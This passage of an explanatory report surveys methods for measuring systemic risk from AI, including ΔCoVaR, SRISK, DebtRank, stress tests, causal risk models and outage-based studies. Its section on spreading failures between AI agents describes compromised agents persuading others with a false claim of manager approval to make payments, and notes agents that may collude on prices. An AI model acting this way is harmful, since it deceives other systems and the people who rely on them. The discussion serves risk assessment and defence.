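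Markets have more extreme weeks than a normal distribution implies, so Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR with quantile regression, which fits a line to the system's worst weeks instead of its average ones. They used weekly share returns for 1,823 American financial firms between 1971 and 2013 and required at least 260 weeks of data per firm. The worst 1% of 260 weeks is only two or three weeks, so estimates for firms with short histories depend on very little data.

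Risk also tends to build up while markets are calm, when a measure based on current prices looks most reassuring. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore built a second version that forecasts ΔCoVaR from a firm's size, its borrowing and how far it funds long-term loans with short-term debt. They calculate that the forecast at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that appeared in the 2007–09 crisis, which is a useful early warning but leaves most of it unpredicted.

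SRISK measures how much capital a firm would lack in a crisis, which Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define as a market fall of more than 10% in a month. The formula is

$$\mathrm{SRISK}=kD-(1-k)(1-L)W$$

where $D$ is the firm's debt, $W$ is the market value of its shares, $L$ is the fraction of that value it would lose in the crisis, and $k$ is the capital it needs as a share of its assets, set at 8%. A bank with $90 billion of debt and shares worth $10 billion, which would lose 30% of their value, would be $0.76 billion short. Brownlees and Engle's ranking for early 2005 already had Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns near the top.

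SRISK is an average over possible outcomes, so a capital surplus in one outcome offsets a shortfall in another. A Federal Reserve note (2020) argues that SRISK is generally too low and proposes a version that defines the shortfall differently.

### What share prices miss

An AI developer without listed shares has no stock returns to put into either formula. If it listed this month, it would not have the minimum 260 weeks of returns that Adrian and Brunnermeier require until the end of 2031. Some developers belong to listed companies such as Alphabet, but they have no separate share price.

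Share prices also respond only to losses that shareholders expect to bear. If a faulty model led hospitals to misdiagnose thousands of patients but the developer never had to compensate them, the developer's share price might hardly change. No market sets a price on whether courts can trust evidence or voters can remove a government. Investors also can't react to a flaw they don't know about, so a hundred banks could have the same flaw without any effect on their share prices until somebody found it.

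Adrian and Brunnermeier stress that a high ΔCoVaR doesn't show that a firm would cause the system's losses, because both may be reacting to the same bad news. To trace how a loss would spread, an assessor needs to know the links between firms.

### Losses that pass from borrower to lender

When a bank gets into difficulty, its lenders lose something before it defaults, because a loan to a weak bank is worth less than a loan to a strong one. DebtRank is a method of following these losses through a network. In the version that Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, set out, a bank that loses 10% of its capital causes its lenders to write down their loans to it by 10%. If $h_i(t)$ is the share of its capital that bank $i$ has lost by round $t$, then

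$$h_i(t+1)=h_i(t)+\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{E_i}\,\big[h_j(t)-h_j(t-1)\big]$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the amount bank $i$ has lent to bank $j$ and $E_i$ is bank $i$'s capital at the start. The loss stops at 100%, when the bank has failed.

Suppose two banks each have £100 million of capital and have lent each other £50 million. Bank B loses £20 million, a fifth of its capital. Bank A writes down its loan to B by a fifth and loses £10 million. B then writes down its loan to A by a tenth and loses another £5 million. The write-downs continue, each half the one before, until total losses approach £40 million, twice the original shock. The original DebtRank let each bank pass on losses only once, which would give £35 million.

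If the two banks had instead lent each other £120 million, each loss would be 1.2 times the one before, and the losses would grow until a bank failed. In a large network, the factor by which losses grow from one round to the next is roughly the largest eigenvalue of the table of loans divided by capital. A shock fades if this eigenvalue is below the contagion threshold of 1, but if it is above 1, at least one bank fails, however small the shock was.

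Bardoscia and colleagues applied the method to 183 listed European banks between 2008 and 2013, with a shock of 0.5% to the assets that each bank held outside the interbank market. Contagion multiplied the losses by about three in normal years and six in the crisis. The banks that could do the most damage were also the most vulnerable to damage from others. The losses were simulated, and the networks were partly invented because the researchers knew only how much each bank had lent and borrowed in total. They generated 100 networks that fitted those totals and averaged the results.

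Losses can also spread between institutions that hold the same assets, even if they have never dealt with each other. *Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* models this for institutions that held the same government bonds in the eurozone debt crisis. Fitted to data from the crisis, the model moved from a mostly stable state to an unstable one, in which even small bondholders mattered. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* extends network measures from banks to ordinary companies, using the credit links of a whole country.

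A similar model for AI would need a table of which firms rely on which AI models and how much each firm would lose without them. Regulators could compile the dependencies from supplier lists. The losses are harder to estimate, because AI has no obvious equivalent of writing down a loan by 10%. A firm whose AI model becomes 10% less accurate might lose nothing, or it might approve a ruinous loan.

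### Failures that spread between AI agents

AI agents increasingly read each other's work and use each other as tools, so a compromised agent can compromise others. Suppose each agent has links to $c$ others on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability $q$. The branching ratio, $\beta=cq$, is the average number of agents that one compromised agent directly compromises. Nagaraj and Lee show that the outcome changes abruptly when $\beta$ passes 1.

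With ten links per agent and an 8% chance of crossing each one, $\beta$ is 0.8. The first agent compromises 0.8 others on average, they compromise 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of five including the first. The total would be about five in a population of ten thousand agents or ten million. Above the threshold, the failure can instead reach a fixed share $S$ of all the agents, which solves

$$S=1-e^{-\beta S}$$

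An agent escapes only if none of its links passes on the compromise from an affected agent, which has probability $e^{-\beta S}$. The affected share $S$ is 31% when $\beta$ is 1.2, 64% when it is 1.6 and 80% when it is 2. Some failures still die out early by chance, about one in five when $\beta$ is 2.

Small errors in measuring $\beta$ near the threshold can therefore cause large errors in the estimated spread. If an assessor puts $\beta$ at 0.9 ± 0.2, the estimated spread ranges from about three compromised agents to 18% of all agents.

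Operators can limit the damage by dividing agents into groups that can't reach each other. With $\beta$ at 2 and four equal groups, a failure that starts in one place reaches at most 20% of the agents instead of 80%. This protects well against accidents but less well against an attacker who can compromise one agent in every group, which would bring the share back to 80%.

Agents can also spread a failure by persuasion. A compromised agent might tell another that a manager has approved a payment, which the second agent then makes with its own legitimate permissions. If the technical links give a branching ratio of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and the failure can reach 31% of the agents. A security team that checked only the technical links would think the system was safe. Adding the two ratios is valid only if a persuaded agent can spread the failure by both routes. If it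 can pass on only the false message, the system in this example stays below the threshold.

Nagaraj and Lee state that their "numerical parameters throughout are illustrative" and leave open how to calibrate them to real deployments and markets. The most important quantities are the hardest to estimate because an operator may have seen only one population-wide failure among its agents, or none. The model also links agents at random, while real networks often have a few heavily connected hubs, which changes the threshold. The model is best treated as a reason to measure the branching ratio, which companies could start doing now. For example, a company could plant a harmless instruction in one agent and count how many others act on it.

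### Stress tests and second-round effects

A stress test can estimate the losses from an event that has never happened, for which share prices and past links are little help. The assessor specifies a severe but plausible shock, lists the firms exposed to it, calculates their direct losses (the first-round effects) and compares these with the firms' reserves. The assessor then calculates what happens when firms that have run short stop paying others, sell assets or withdraw credit (the second-round effects). Each round can start another, so the assessor continues until the extra losses become negligible.

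Suppose 100 firms use the same AI model and each loses £2 million for every day without it. A three-day outage costs them £600 million. If 20 of them have less than £6 million in cash and stop paying their suppliers, and each default costs the suppliers £10 million, the second round adds £200 million. A five-day outage costs the firms £1 billion directly. If 50 of them run out of cash, the second round adds £500 million. The outage is two thirds longer, but the second-round losses are two and a half times as large. An assessor who tested only the three-day outage and scaled up the result in proportion to its length would have estimated second-round losses of about £333 million, a third too low.

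Assessors can also run a reverse stress test, which starts with an unacceptable result, such as half the firms failing to pay their suppliers, and looks for what could cause it. Nagaraj and Lee consider this especially important for AI agents because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. In this example, five days without the model would produce that result, so the firms can check whether the model's supplier could take that long to restore service.

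Second-round effects depend on how people and machines react, which a spreadsheet of exposures doesn't show. An agent-based simulation models these reactions by giving each trader or firm a rule of behaviour and letting them interact many times under different conditions. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 1 April 2026, the Bank of England described work of this kind with authorities abroad, but gave no results. The Bank wants to learn when AI trading agents would herd and so make a crisis worse. The work could also explore how to design the agents' objectives to take account of public policy.

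The same letter said that financial firms didn't yet appear to use generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that this could change quickly. Simulations therefore have to describe behaviour that few people have seen in a real market, and their results depend heavily on the models, prompts and information researchers choose. In the simulated markets of Ross and colleagues, the same AI traders stabilised or distorted prices depending on what they read.

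Nagaraj and Lee's warning about agents that share no model depends on the conjecture that agents defer to each other more in a crisis. That conjecture is worth testing directly, and Nagaraj and Lee suggest repeating Hansen and Lee's trading experiment with less time to decide, weaker or conflicting signals, or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. This would measure the change in deference instead of assuming it, and would be cheap compared with most of the measurements an assessor needs.

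Stress tests can also cover systems outside finance. Darius and colleagues describe an electricity grid in which AI agents buy and sell power, and consider how the agents might herd or quietly collude on prices. An assessor could turn this description into a stress test by adding the size of the price swings and the grid operators' reserves.

### Causal models from capability to harm

A stress test estimates the size of a loss but usually not its probability. Causal risk models are meant to estimate both by dividing the path from an AI capability to a harm into steps. For a cyberattack, the expected annual loss is the number of attempts per year times the chance that an attempt completes every step times the damage per success.

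Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. On each attempt, they have a 20% chance of getting into a network, a 50% chance of then avoiding detection and a 10% chance of then causing serious damage. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and if each success costs £5 million, the expected annual loss is £50 million. If AI raises the three chances to 30%, 60% and 20%, the success rate becomes 3.6% and the expected annual loss £180 million. AI might also increase the number of attempts, which would raise the loss in proportion.

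For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues reviewed the methods and held a workshop with 22 experts. One approach starts from historical losses, and experts then estimate how a given benchmark score would change each step. Another uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It can include defences and be updated with new evidence. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so it is poorly suited to losses that pass back and forth between banks.

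Both approaches combine three kinds of data, all with serious weaknesses. Benchmarks show whether a model has an ability but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident reports are patchy and often don't record whether AI was involved. Expert judgment is used where other data is missing, but few experts know both AI and the field in question. Some researchers have replaced the experts with language models, which is cheaper but means relying on AI to estimate the danger of AI.

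Most of the models also treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose an assessor thinks the next AI model has a 50% chance of mastering each of three steps in an attack. The chance that it masters all three is 12.5% if the steps are independent, but 50% if one underlying skill decides them all. Modelling the correlations properly takes a lot of work, because five parameters have ten pairs and ten have 45.

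Nobody has been able to check these models against real catastrophes of the kind they cover, since none has happened. Researchers can check parts of them, for instance by running a randomised trial of how much an AI model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' guess. The models are also static and leave out how defenders respond. They include only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Jackson and colleagues still consider them useful for comparing remedies, because two models can give different figures for the expected damage but the same result for which defence would reduce it most. If several differently built models all rank the same defence first, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

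Disagreement between two risk estimates can also be a sign that one of them misses a channel. Nagaraj and Lee compare an estimate built up from individual agents with one based on a few observable system-wide indicators. In their simulated example, the indicators explained 95% of the variation in risk when they captured every channel and 53% when one channel was hidden. An assessor whose two estimates disagree should look for a missing channel before averaging them.

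### Why channels can't simply be added

Jackson and colleagues cover misuse and some kinds of loss of control but leave out job losses. Nagaraj and Lee cover AI agents, and DebtRank covers loans. Estimating each channel with its own method and adding up the results gives the wrong total when the channels share a cause.

Suppose three channels each have a 5% chance of occurring in any year: a wave of cyberattacks, the failure of a widely used model, and a surge of loan defaults after AI replaces workers. If they are independent, all three occur in the same year 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000 years on average.

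Now suppose that one year in ten is a year of fast growth in AI capability. In such a year, each channel has a 32% chance of striking, because attackers get new tools, firms adopt models before testing them properly, and workers have less time to adjust. In other years the chance is 2%. Each channel still strikes in 5% of years overall, since 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. The chance that all three strike together is now

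$$0.1\times 0.32^3+0.9\times 0.02^3\approx 0.0033$$

or 0.33%, about 26 times as high.

| Channels that strike in a year | Independent | With fast-growth years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 87.9% |
| Exactly one | 13.5% | 9.6% |
| Exactly two | 0.71% | 2.2% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 0.33% |

The chance of at least one bad event in a given year falls from 14.3% to 12.1% because the bad events now cluster in fewer years. A regulator who counted the years with at least one bad event would conclude that the second scenario was slightly safer.

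The clustering matters because reserves can absorb only a limited loss at once. If each channel costs £10 billion and the financial system can absorb £25 billion, the system survives any two of them and fails if all three strike. The expected loss is £1.5 billion a year in both columns, so adding up expected losses would not show that the system fails 26 times as often in the second.

One channel can also set off another. If a wave of cyberattacks and a model failure each had a 5% chance of happening in a given year, both would happen in 0.25% of years if they were independent, but in 2% of years if the cyberattacks raised the chance of a model failure to 40%. Combining the channels can also count one loss twice, because a cyberattack that shuts down an AI supplier could appear in the estimates for both channels.

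Channels can also offset each other. A crash in AI shares is more likely when progress disappoints, which is when sudden job losses are least likely. Suppose such a crash replaces the loan defaults in the example. It never happens in fast-growth years but has a 5.6% chance in other years, which again makes 5% overall. All three channels then occur together in 0.002% of years, about a sixth of the figure for independent channels. The assessor therefore has to check, for each pair of channels, whether the same conditions make both more likely.

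The practical remedy is to run the same scenario through every channel's model. An assessor might specify a year in which capability grows twice as fast as expected, estimate the cyber losses, model failures and loan defaults in that year, and then do the same for a year in which it grows more slowly than expected. Central banks have so far tended to study one channel at a time. In its July scenario of a fall in AI shares, for example, the Bank of England left job losses for later work.

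The probabilities in the example are invented, and no historical record is long enough to estimate the joint probability, because even at 0.33% all three channels would fail in the same year only about once in 300 years. Each channel's chance of failure in a fast-growth year is easier to study, as is whether the current year is one. If it is, the example gives a 69% chance of at least one failure and a 3.3% chance of all three, and an assessor who kept using the long-run average of 5% per channel would greatly underestimate the risk.

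## Identifying the channels from data

If banks that use the same AI model start losing money in the same months, the cause may be the model, rising interest rates, or a fall in house prices that hits every lender. Identification means using data to show that one thing causes another and to rule out rival explanations. For AI, researchers have come close on a few early steps, but nobody has done it for the breakdown of a whole system.

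### What a causal claim needs

To identify a channel, researchers need AI use to vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as it does when a power failure cuts off one AI supplier's customers. They also need a comparison group to show what would have happened without the change, and an outcome that measures the channel itself. The danger of shared models is that banks err together, so a study of that channel should measure how closely their errors match. Average profit is a poor substitute because banks can lose money at the same time for unrelated reasons.

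The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose 50 banks adopt the same AI credit model in January and 50 others don't. The table gives invented figures for the average correlation between two banks' unexpected loan losses.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
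| Non-adopters | 0.22 | 0.30 | +0.08 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.07 |

Losses became more alike in both groups, perhaps because the economy slowed. The estimated effect of the model is the extra increase of 0.07 among adopters. Looking only at the adopters would have given an estimate of 0.15, and comparing the two groups only in the second year would have given 0.05.

The estimate assumes that without the model, the adopters' figure would have risen by 0.08, as the other group's did. If the adopters' figure had already been rising by 0.05 a year faster than the other group's, only 0.02 could be attributed to the model. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups' trends differed in several earlier periods.

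Systemic effects cause a further problem because they spread to the comparison group. If adopters all sell the same assets, prices fall for the non-adopters too. Suppose this accounts for 0.03 of the non-adopters' rise. The model's true effect on the adopters is then 0.10, and the method understates it by 0.03 because it subtracts the non-adopters' whole rise, including the part the adopters caused.

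### Why systemic effects are hard to isolate

Systemic events are rare. Suppose a banking system fails once in 50 years on average, and AI may have doubled that rate. The chance of ten years without a failure is 82% if AI has no effect and 66% if it doubles the rate. After such a decade, someone who began by thinking both possibilities equally likely would still put the chance that AI had doubled the rate at 45%. Researchers therefore mostly study more frequent events, such as shares moving together, and have to argue separately that these lead to a breakdown.

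New models also reach almost everyone on the same day. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few places lacked access and could serve as a comparison. Most people who didn't use it had chosen not to, and they differ from the people who used it.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned annual abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points higher than other funds did. A newer version puts the advantage at 2 to 4 points and attributes part of it to the funds' AI talent. A fund that can hire such people may have other advantages too, so the earlier version also used ChatGPT outages as a test, since funds lose the tool during an outage but keep their staff.

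Peers can move together without influencing each other. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, because a person and a mirror image also move together, and an observer who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell which one was leading. Suppose each bank's loss depends on the average loss of its group, $\bar y$, with strength $b$, and on a shared condition such as the interest rate, $x$, with strength $c$. Averaging over the group gives

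$$\bar y=b\bar y+cx,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar y=\frac{c}{1-b}\,x$$

A one-point rise in $x$ raises average losses by 2 if $b$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 1, and also if $b$ is 0 and $c$ is 2. The two groups of banks therefore have the same average losses, even though the first is contagious and the second is only sensitive to interest rates.

The last obstacle is that behaviour changes when capability does. Most of the studies below cover ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, when people asked it questions and acted on the answers themselves. Current agents can complete far longer tasks on their own. An effect measured well in 2023 may have grown, vanished or changed sign by publication.

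### A study of American banks

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find systemic risk from AI in bank data. It links company filings to Federal Reserve data for 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025. It counts a bank as an adopter if a filing mentions generative AI or any of several related terms, including "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor". A bank could therefore count as an adopter without using a language model, and a bank that used one without mentioning it would count as a non-adopter.

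Kikuchi's main estimate is that adoption lowers banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points, against an average of about 10.8%. Kikuchi calls this an implementation tax. The estimate comes from a form of difference-in-differences that gives more weight to comparison banks whose earlier profits followed a similar path to the adopters'.

From a starting sample of 809 institutions, the 428-point estimate uses only ten adopters and 36 comparison banks, and the separate estimate for large banks uses four adopters and eight comparison banks. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In the same analysis, return on assets fell by 0.46 percentage points, which would cost a median-sized bank, with $5.8 billion of assets, about $27 million a year.

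Timing is another weakness. The study treats ChatGPT's release as an outside shock and starts the treatment period in the first quarter of 2023. The release was unrelated to any one bank's profits, but each bank chose whether to adopt. Silicon Valley Bank failed in that quarter, while rising interest rates were squeezing many American lenders. With ten adopters, a few banks that suffered more than most could produce much of the result.

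Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter estimates don't fit the headline result. Adopters' returns fall behind before adoption, then jump in the quarter when they first mention AI. Return on assets goes from about 0.10 points below the comparison to 0.30 points above it. By the paper's own standard, the estimates for quarters before adoption should be close to zero if the method is valid. Kikuchi suggests that banks were already paying for AI before they mentioned it. That is possible, but then those quarters can't serve as a baseline without AI.

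Kikuchi reports similar results when adoption requires mentions in two consecutive quarters, or when it excludes standard risk warnings. Moving the treatment date to 2020 produces no significant effect, and neither does assigning adoption to banks at random. These robustness checks make it less likely that the method produces spurious falls in profit, but they can't rule out a different shock that hit the same banks in 2023.

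Kikuchi bases the claim about systemic risk on a separate analysis, in which a bank's return on equity is higher when more of its peers have adopted AI. The difference is 0.68 percentage points in the full sample and 3.13 points among large banks. Kikuchi takes these positive spillovers as evidence that American banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled", so that a fault in a widely used model could harm them all at once.

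The paper defines coupling as a correlation between banks' AI-driven decisions that rises when they share suppliers, but its estimates don't measure this because they use no data on the decisions or the suppliers. They link banks by size instead, so two banks of equal size get the strongest link even if they use rival models. If one bank is about six times as large as the other, the link still gets 61% of that weight before the weights are scaled to add up to one. The outcome is profit, and peers' adoption raises it, so the study observes no joint failure. Banks of similar size might also do well together because they make similar loans, which is Manski's problem again. Kikuchi acknowledges the lack of data on suppliers but says that better data would make the estimates more precise.

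Some of the spillover figures are also weaker than they look. Kikuchi describes the 0.68 points as the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in peers' adoption, but in the paper's equation it is the effect of going from no peers using AI to all of them using it, a far larger change. When peers are nearby banks rather than banks of similar size, the estimates are only 1.4 and 1.2 standard errors from zero, although the table marks them as significant. The regressions use 24,270 observations, exactly 809 banks times 30 quarters, while the summary statistics include only 13,777 observations of returns. This suggests that Kikuchi filled in many missing values.

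A direct test would use data on each bank's credit-model supplier and loan losses. When a supplier updates a model, its customers' lending decisions may all shift on the same day, while decisions at banks with other suppliers should not. If the similarity of unexpected losses then rose more among the customers than among the other banks, the shared model would be the most likely reason.

### Outages as natural experiments

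An outage takes a service away from all its users, usually for reasons unrelated to them. Researchers can then compare the same people with and without the service, which removes most of the differences between adopters and everyone else from the comparison.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 left clear evidence of this kind. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware attacks when it happened. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. The links through which hospitals share patient records failed 128 times that day, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before and 10.5 in the two weeks after.

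A jump that large on the day of a known fault is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The scans also gave at least indirect evidence of effects on care, because 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services were ones that doctors or patients used directly, such as imaging systems and fetal monitors. But the study has no comparison group of hospitals without CrowdStrike's software, and it didn't measure harm to patients. Costa, Cró and colleagues studied the same outage through airline share prices, which don't reflect the time stranded passengers lost.

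A poorly chosen outcome measure can hide even an event as large as the CrowdStrike failure. In an analysis for the Internet Society, researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the company Benocs found that total internet traffic showed little sign of the failure because its effects on separate services partly masked each other. The effects became visible only when the researchers looked at each service on its own.

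For AI itself, most of the evidence comes from share trading during ChatGPT outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) concluded in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that a significant number of investors use ChatGPT in ways that affect their trades. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading volume was roughly 6% lower during eight outages in 2023. These findings show that investors use ChatGPT when trading, but not that it leads them to make similar trades.

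In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) asked whether they do, so the study's outcome is much closer to the channel than Kikuchi's. It compares five-minute intervals during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Small investors made 6.3% fewer trades during outages, and shares moved together less. The strongest common pattern in share returns explained 11.4% of their variation across the market, compared with 17.0% at normal times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, and firm-specific volatility by 12.1%.

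This is the best evidence so far that a shared AI model makes real investors act alike, but it is far from conclusive. The sample has 1.6 million observations but only 21 outages, and market-wide conditions vary only from one outage to the next. A 6% drop in small investors' trades also seems too small to explain a 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility, so some of the outages may have happened to fall on quiet days. OpenAI's incident reports gave a cause for 11 of the 21 outages, none related to the stock market. The data don't include what investors asked ChatGPT or what any one account traded.

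Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 outages and other incidents at 30 providers of AI and computing services in 2025 and 2026. Wu matched it to the records of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when a trader releases a new program and when the program trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts that released a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (interval 49% to 92%). Programs already running kept trading, and trades that exploit price gaps between exchanges ran at 99% of their usual rate during outages (96% to 102%).

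The unchanged trading would have been weak evidence on its own, because these traders might never have used commercial AI. The fall in new programs indicates that they probably do use it, but to write software rather than to run it. Releases of other software by the same accounts hardly changed. In Wu's main sample, sales of borrowers' collateral fell to a quarter of their normal rate during outages. These sales come in bursts when prices move, and Wu leaves open whether the outages contributed to the fall.

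Some outages disrupt more than AI, which makes it harder to isolate AI's effect on trading. In November 2025 a fault at the internet company Cloudflare took down ChatGPT along with many other websites, so a fall in trading that day could have had several causes. Among the AI outages in Wu's registry with a stated cause, 27% started with a cloud supplier, but 95% of the providers' status reports list no cause. Wu therefore removed comparison periods that overlapped with known cloud failures. Wu also tested whether such failures explained the fall in new trading programs and found that they didn't.

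Investors can also switch to another model during an outage, which makes the first one look less important than it is. In Lee's account, Cheng called fears that a single tool's outage would shut down the market "unwarranted because competing tools are available", but warned that all of these tools could mislead people. An outage can't undo what people have learned from using AI. Wu cites research on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. An outage study would show no effect of AI on their speed, although it had made them faster.

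An outage makes the model unavailable, so it can show who depends on the model but not what happens when the model keeps running and gives everyone the same wrong answer.

### Bans and staggered access

A ban lasts longer than an outage and affects one country at a time, so neighbouring countries can serve as a comparison group. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month.

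Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. They used the activity of more than 36,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub over four working days on either side of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work.

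*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the study, reported a brief fall in new software releases, which suggested that the ban hurt productivity. The two findings can both be true, because they concern different outcomes and different groups of programmers. Still, the same ban led to nearly opposite headlines, so researchers have good reason to choose their outcome before they see the data. The ban also didn't fully cut off access to AI, since programmers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant, and some evidence suggests that Italians quickly turned to tools that hide a user's location.

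Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Lost output can't explain a gap that large. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or other news may have hurt technology companies in the same weeks.

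The studies of bans and outages also differ on how AI affects markets. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that during the Italian ban, analysts' forecasts became less accurate and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, a sign that shares had become harder to trade. The study by He found that this gap narrowed by 4.4% on one measure during the American outages. Both results could be right, because a ban lasting weeks mainly deprives analysts of a tool for their reports, while an outage of an hour or two interrupts small investors as they trade. An assessor can't assume that either result applies to banks.

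He also cites a study by Even-Tov and colleagues, which found that the ban made the shares within investors' portfolios more closely correlated. This suggests that ChatGPT had been helping people diversify. That can be reconciled with the finding that ChatGPT makes investors act alike, because if everyone follows the same good advice, each portfolio becomes more varied but also more like the others.

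Restricted models could provide better experiments if researchers compared the organisations that get them first with those still waiting. This comparison would be misleading now because developers tend to choose organisations with strong security teams. If 200 hospitals qualified for early access and a lottery gave it to 100 of them three months before the rest, researchers could measure the effect of access much more reliably by comparing unrepaired software flaws in the two groups. A delay between releases in two regions could also work if the developer's reason for it were unrelated to conditions in either region.

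Announcements of wider access are a weaker substitute. Wu looked at six of them in 2026 and found no burst of new trading programs afterwards. But only a handful of days had suitable comparison dates, and all of those days were around a single change in OpenAI's policy, so the result is very weak evidence that there was no effect.

### What account records showed about the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the price of E-mini futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by about 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Many people blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, but price data alone couldn't show whether these traders had caused the fall.

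In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used regulators' records of every trade in these futures that day and on the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They sorted about 15,000 accounts by how they traded and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounts followed the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days, buying a little as the price fell and then quickly selling again. The main selling pressure came from one large investor's automated program.

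An official US investigation of the crash, published in September 2010, shows why it matters which account made each trade. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. The same contracts were passing rapidly between the same few traders, so the volume alone would have given the false impression that there were plenty of buyers.

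These records could rule out a popular explanation, that the high-frequency programs had suddenly changed their behaviour. They couldn't show whether the crash would have happened without those programs, because there was no comparable market without them. Records of completed trades also leave out orders that traders cancel. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders on the day of the crash that he never meant to carry out, and people still disagree about how much those orders contributed to it.

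An AI version of this study would also need data on which model was behind each decision. Regulators could then check whether accounts using the same model began selling within seconds of each other, and whether they had also done so on calm days. Without that data, regulators could show that a group of accounts sold together but would have to guess why.

### What simulations identify

In a laboratory, researchers create the variation themselves. Ross and colleagues could run the same market with true and with false information, changing nothing else, so the false information must have caused the difference in their results. A simulation can also produce a hundred crashes in an afternoon, so researchers aren't limited by how rarely real crashes occur.

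Laboratory experiments can establish cause and effect only for the factors that researchers vary. Ross and colleagues, for example, compared seven existing models that differed in age and training as well as capability, so their laboratory result shows only a correlation between capability and similar trading. They also call it an open question whether the same thing happens outside finance.

A simulation also cannot show how many real firms use a model, what instructions they give it, or whether a manager would step in. Field data can supply some of this information. If He's result holds with more outages and account records, it would suggest that shared reasoning persists among real investors. The simulated markets could then help explain when it does harm.

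### The evidence for each channel

The table rates the evidence for each step from AI to a systemic breakdown. "Observed" means that someone has recorded the step directly. "Estimated" means that researchers have used real data and a comparison to attribute an effect to AI. "Simulated" means that the result comes from a model or an experiment with artificial markets, and "argued" means that the case rests on reasoning or on comparison with other events. A low rating doesn't make a channel less dangerous. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the uses of AI that attract attention may not be the ones most likely to create systemic risk.

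| Channel | First effects of AI | Spread to many firms or people | Breakdown of a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Observed: AI finds flaws faster, and some suppliers repair more | Observed for a faulty update without AI (CrowdStrike); argued for AI-enabled attacks | Argued |
| Outage of a shared model | Observed: outages are frequent | Estimated: new trading programs stall, existing ones keep trading | Argued |
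| Errors in shared models | Observed in tests: different models make the same mistakes | Estimated from 21 outages: shares move together more when ChatGPT is available; simulated for false information | Argued |
| Share prices and credit | Observed: large falls in AI shares and rapid growth in AI debt | Observed: hedge funds amplified recent falls; simulated for a severe crash | Simulated: British banks withstand a 45% fall in American shares |
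| Job losses and defaults | Argued: hiring is weak, but other causes fit too | Argued | Argued |
| Concentrated power | Observed: shares of computing power and the length of leads | Argued | Argued |

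## Arguing from analogy, and acting before the evidence is in

Nobody has yet seen AI cause a whole system to fail, so the last step of nearly every channel rests on argument, much of it by analogy with past events. These analogies support different conclusions. The 2008 financial crisis suggests that hidden connections can bring down an economy, the dot-com crash suggests that investors will lose money but everyone else will recover, and electricity suggests that there will be decades to adjust. An assessor needs a way to tell which parts of each analogy hold for AI.

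### A test for analogies

In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things are alike. An analogy between language models and mortgages therefore depends on whether the same causes lead to the same effects in both, not on whether they look similar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a table that the philosopher Mary Hesse used to assess analogies. One column lists facts about the known case, and the other lists their counterparts in the new one. The reader compares the columns and asks how the facts within each column cause one another. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The similarities are real, but they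 give his conclusion very weak support because he had not shown that they make the Earth habitable.

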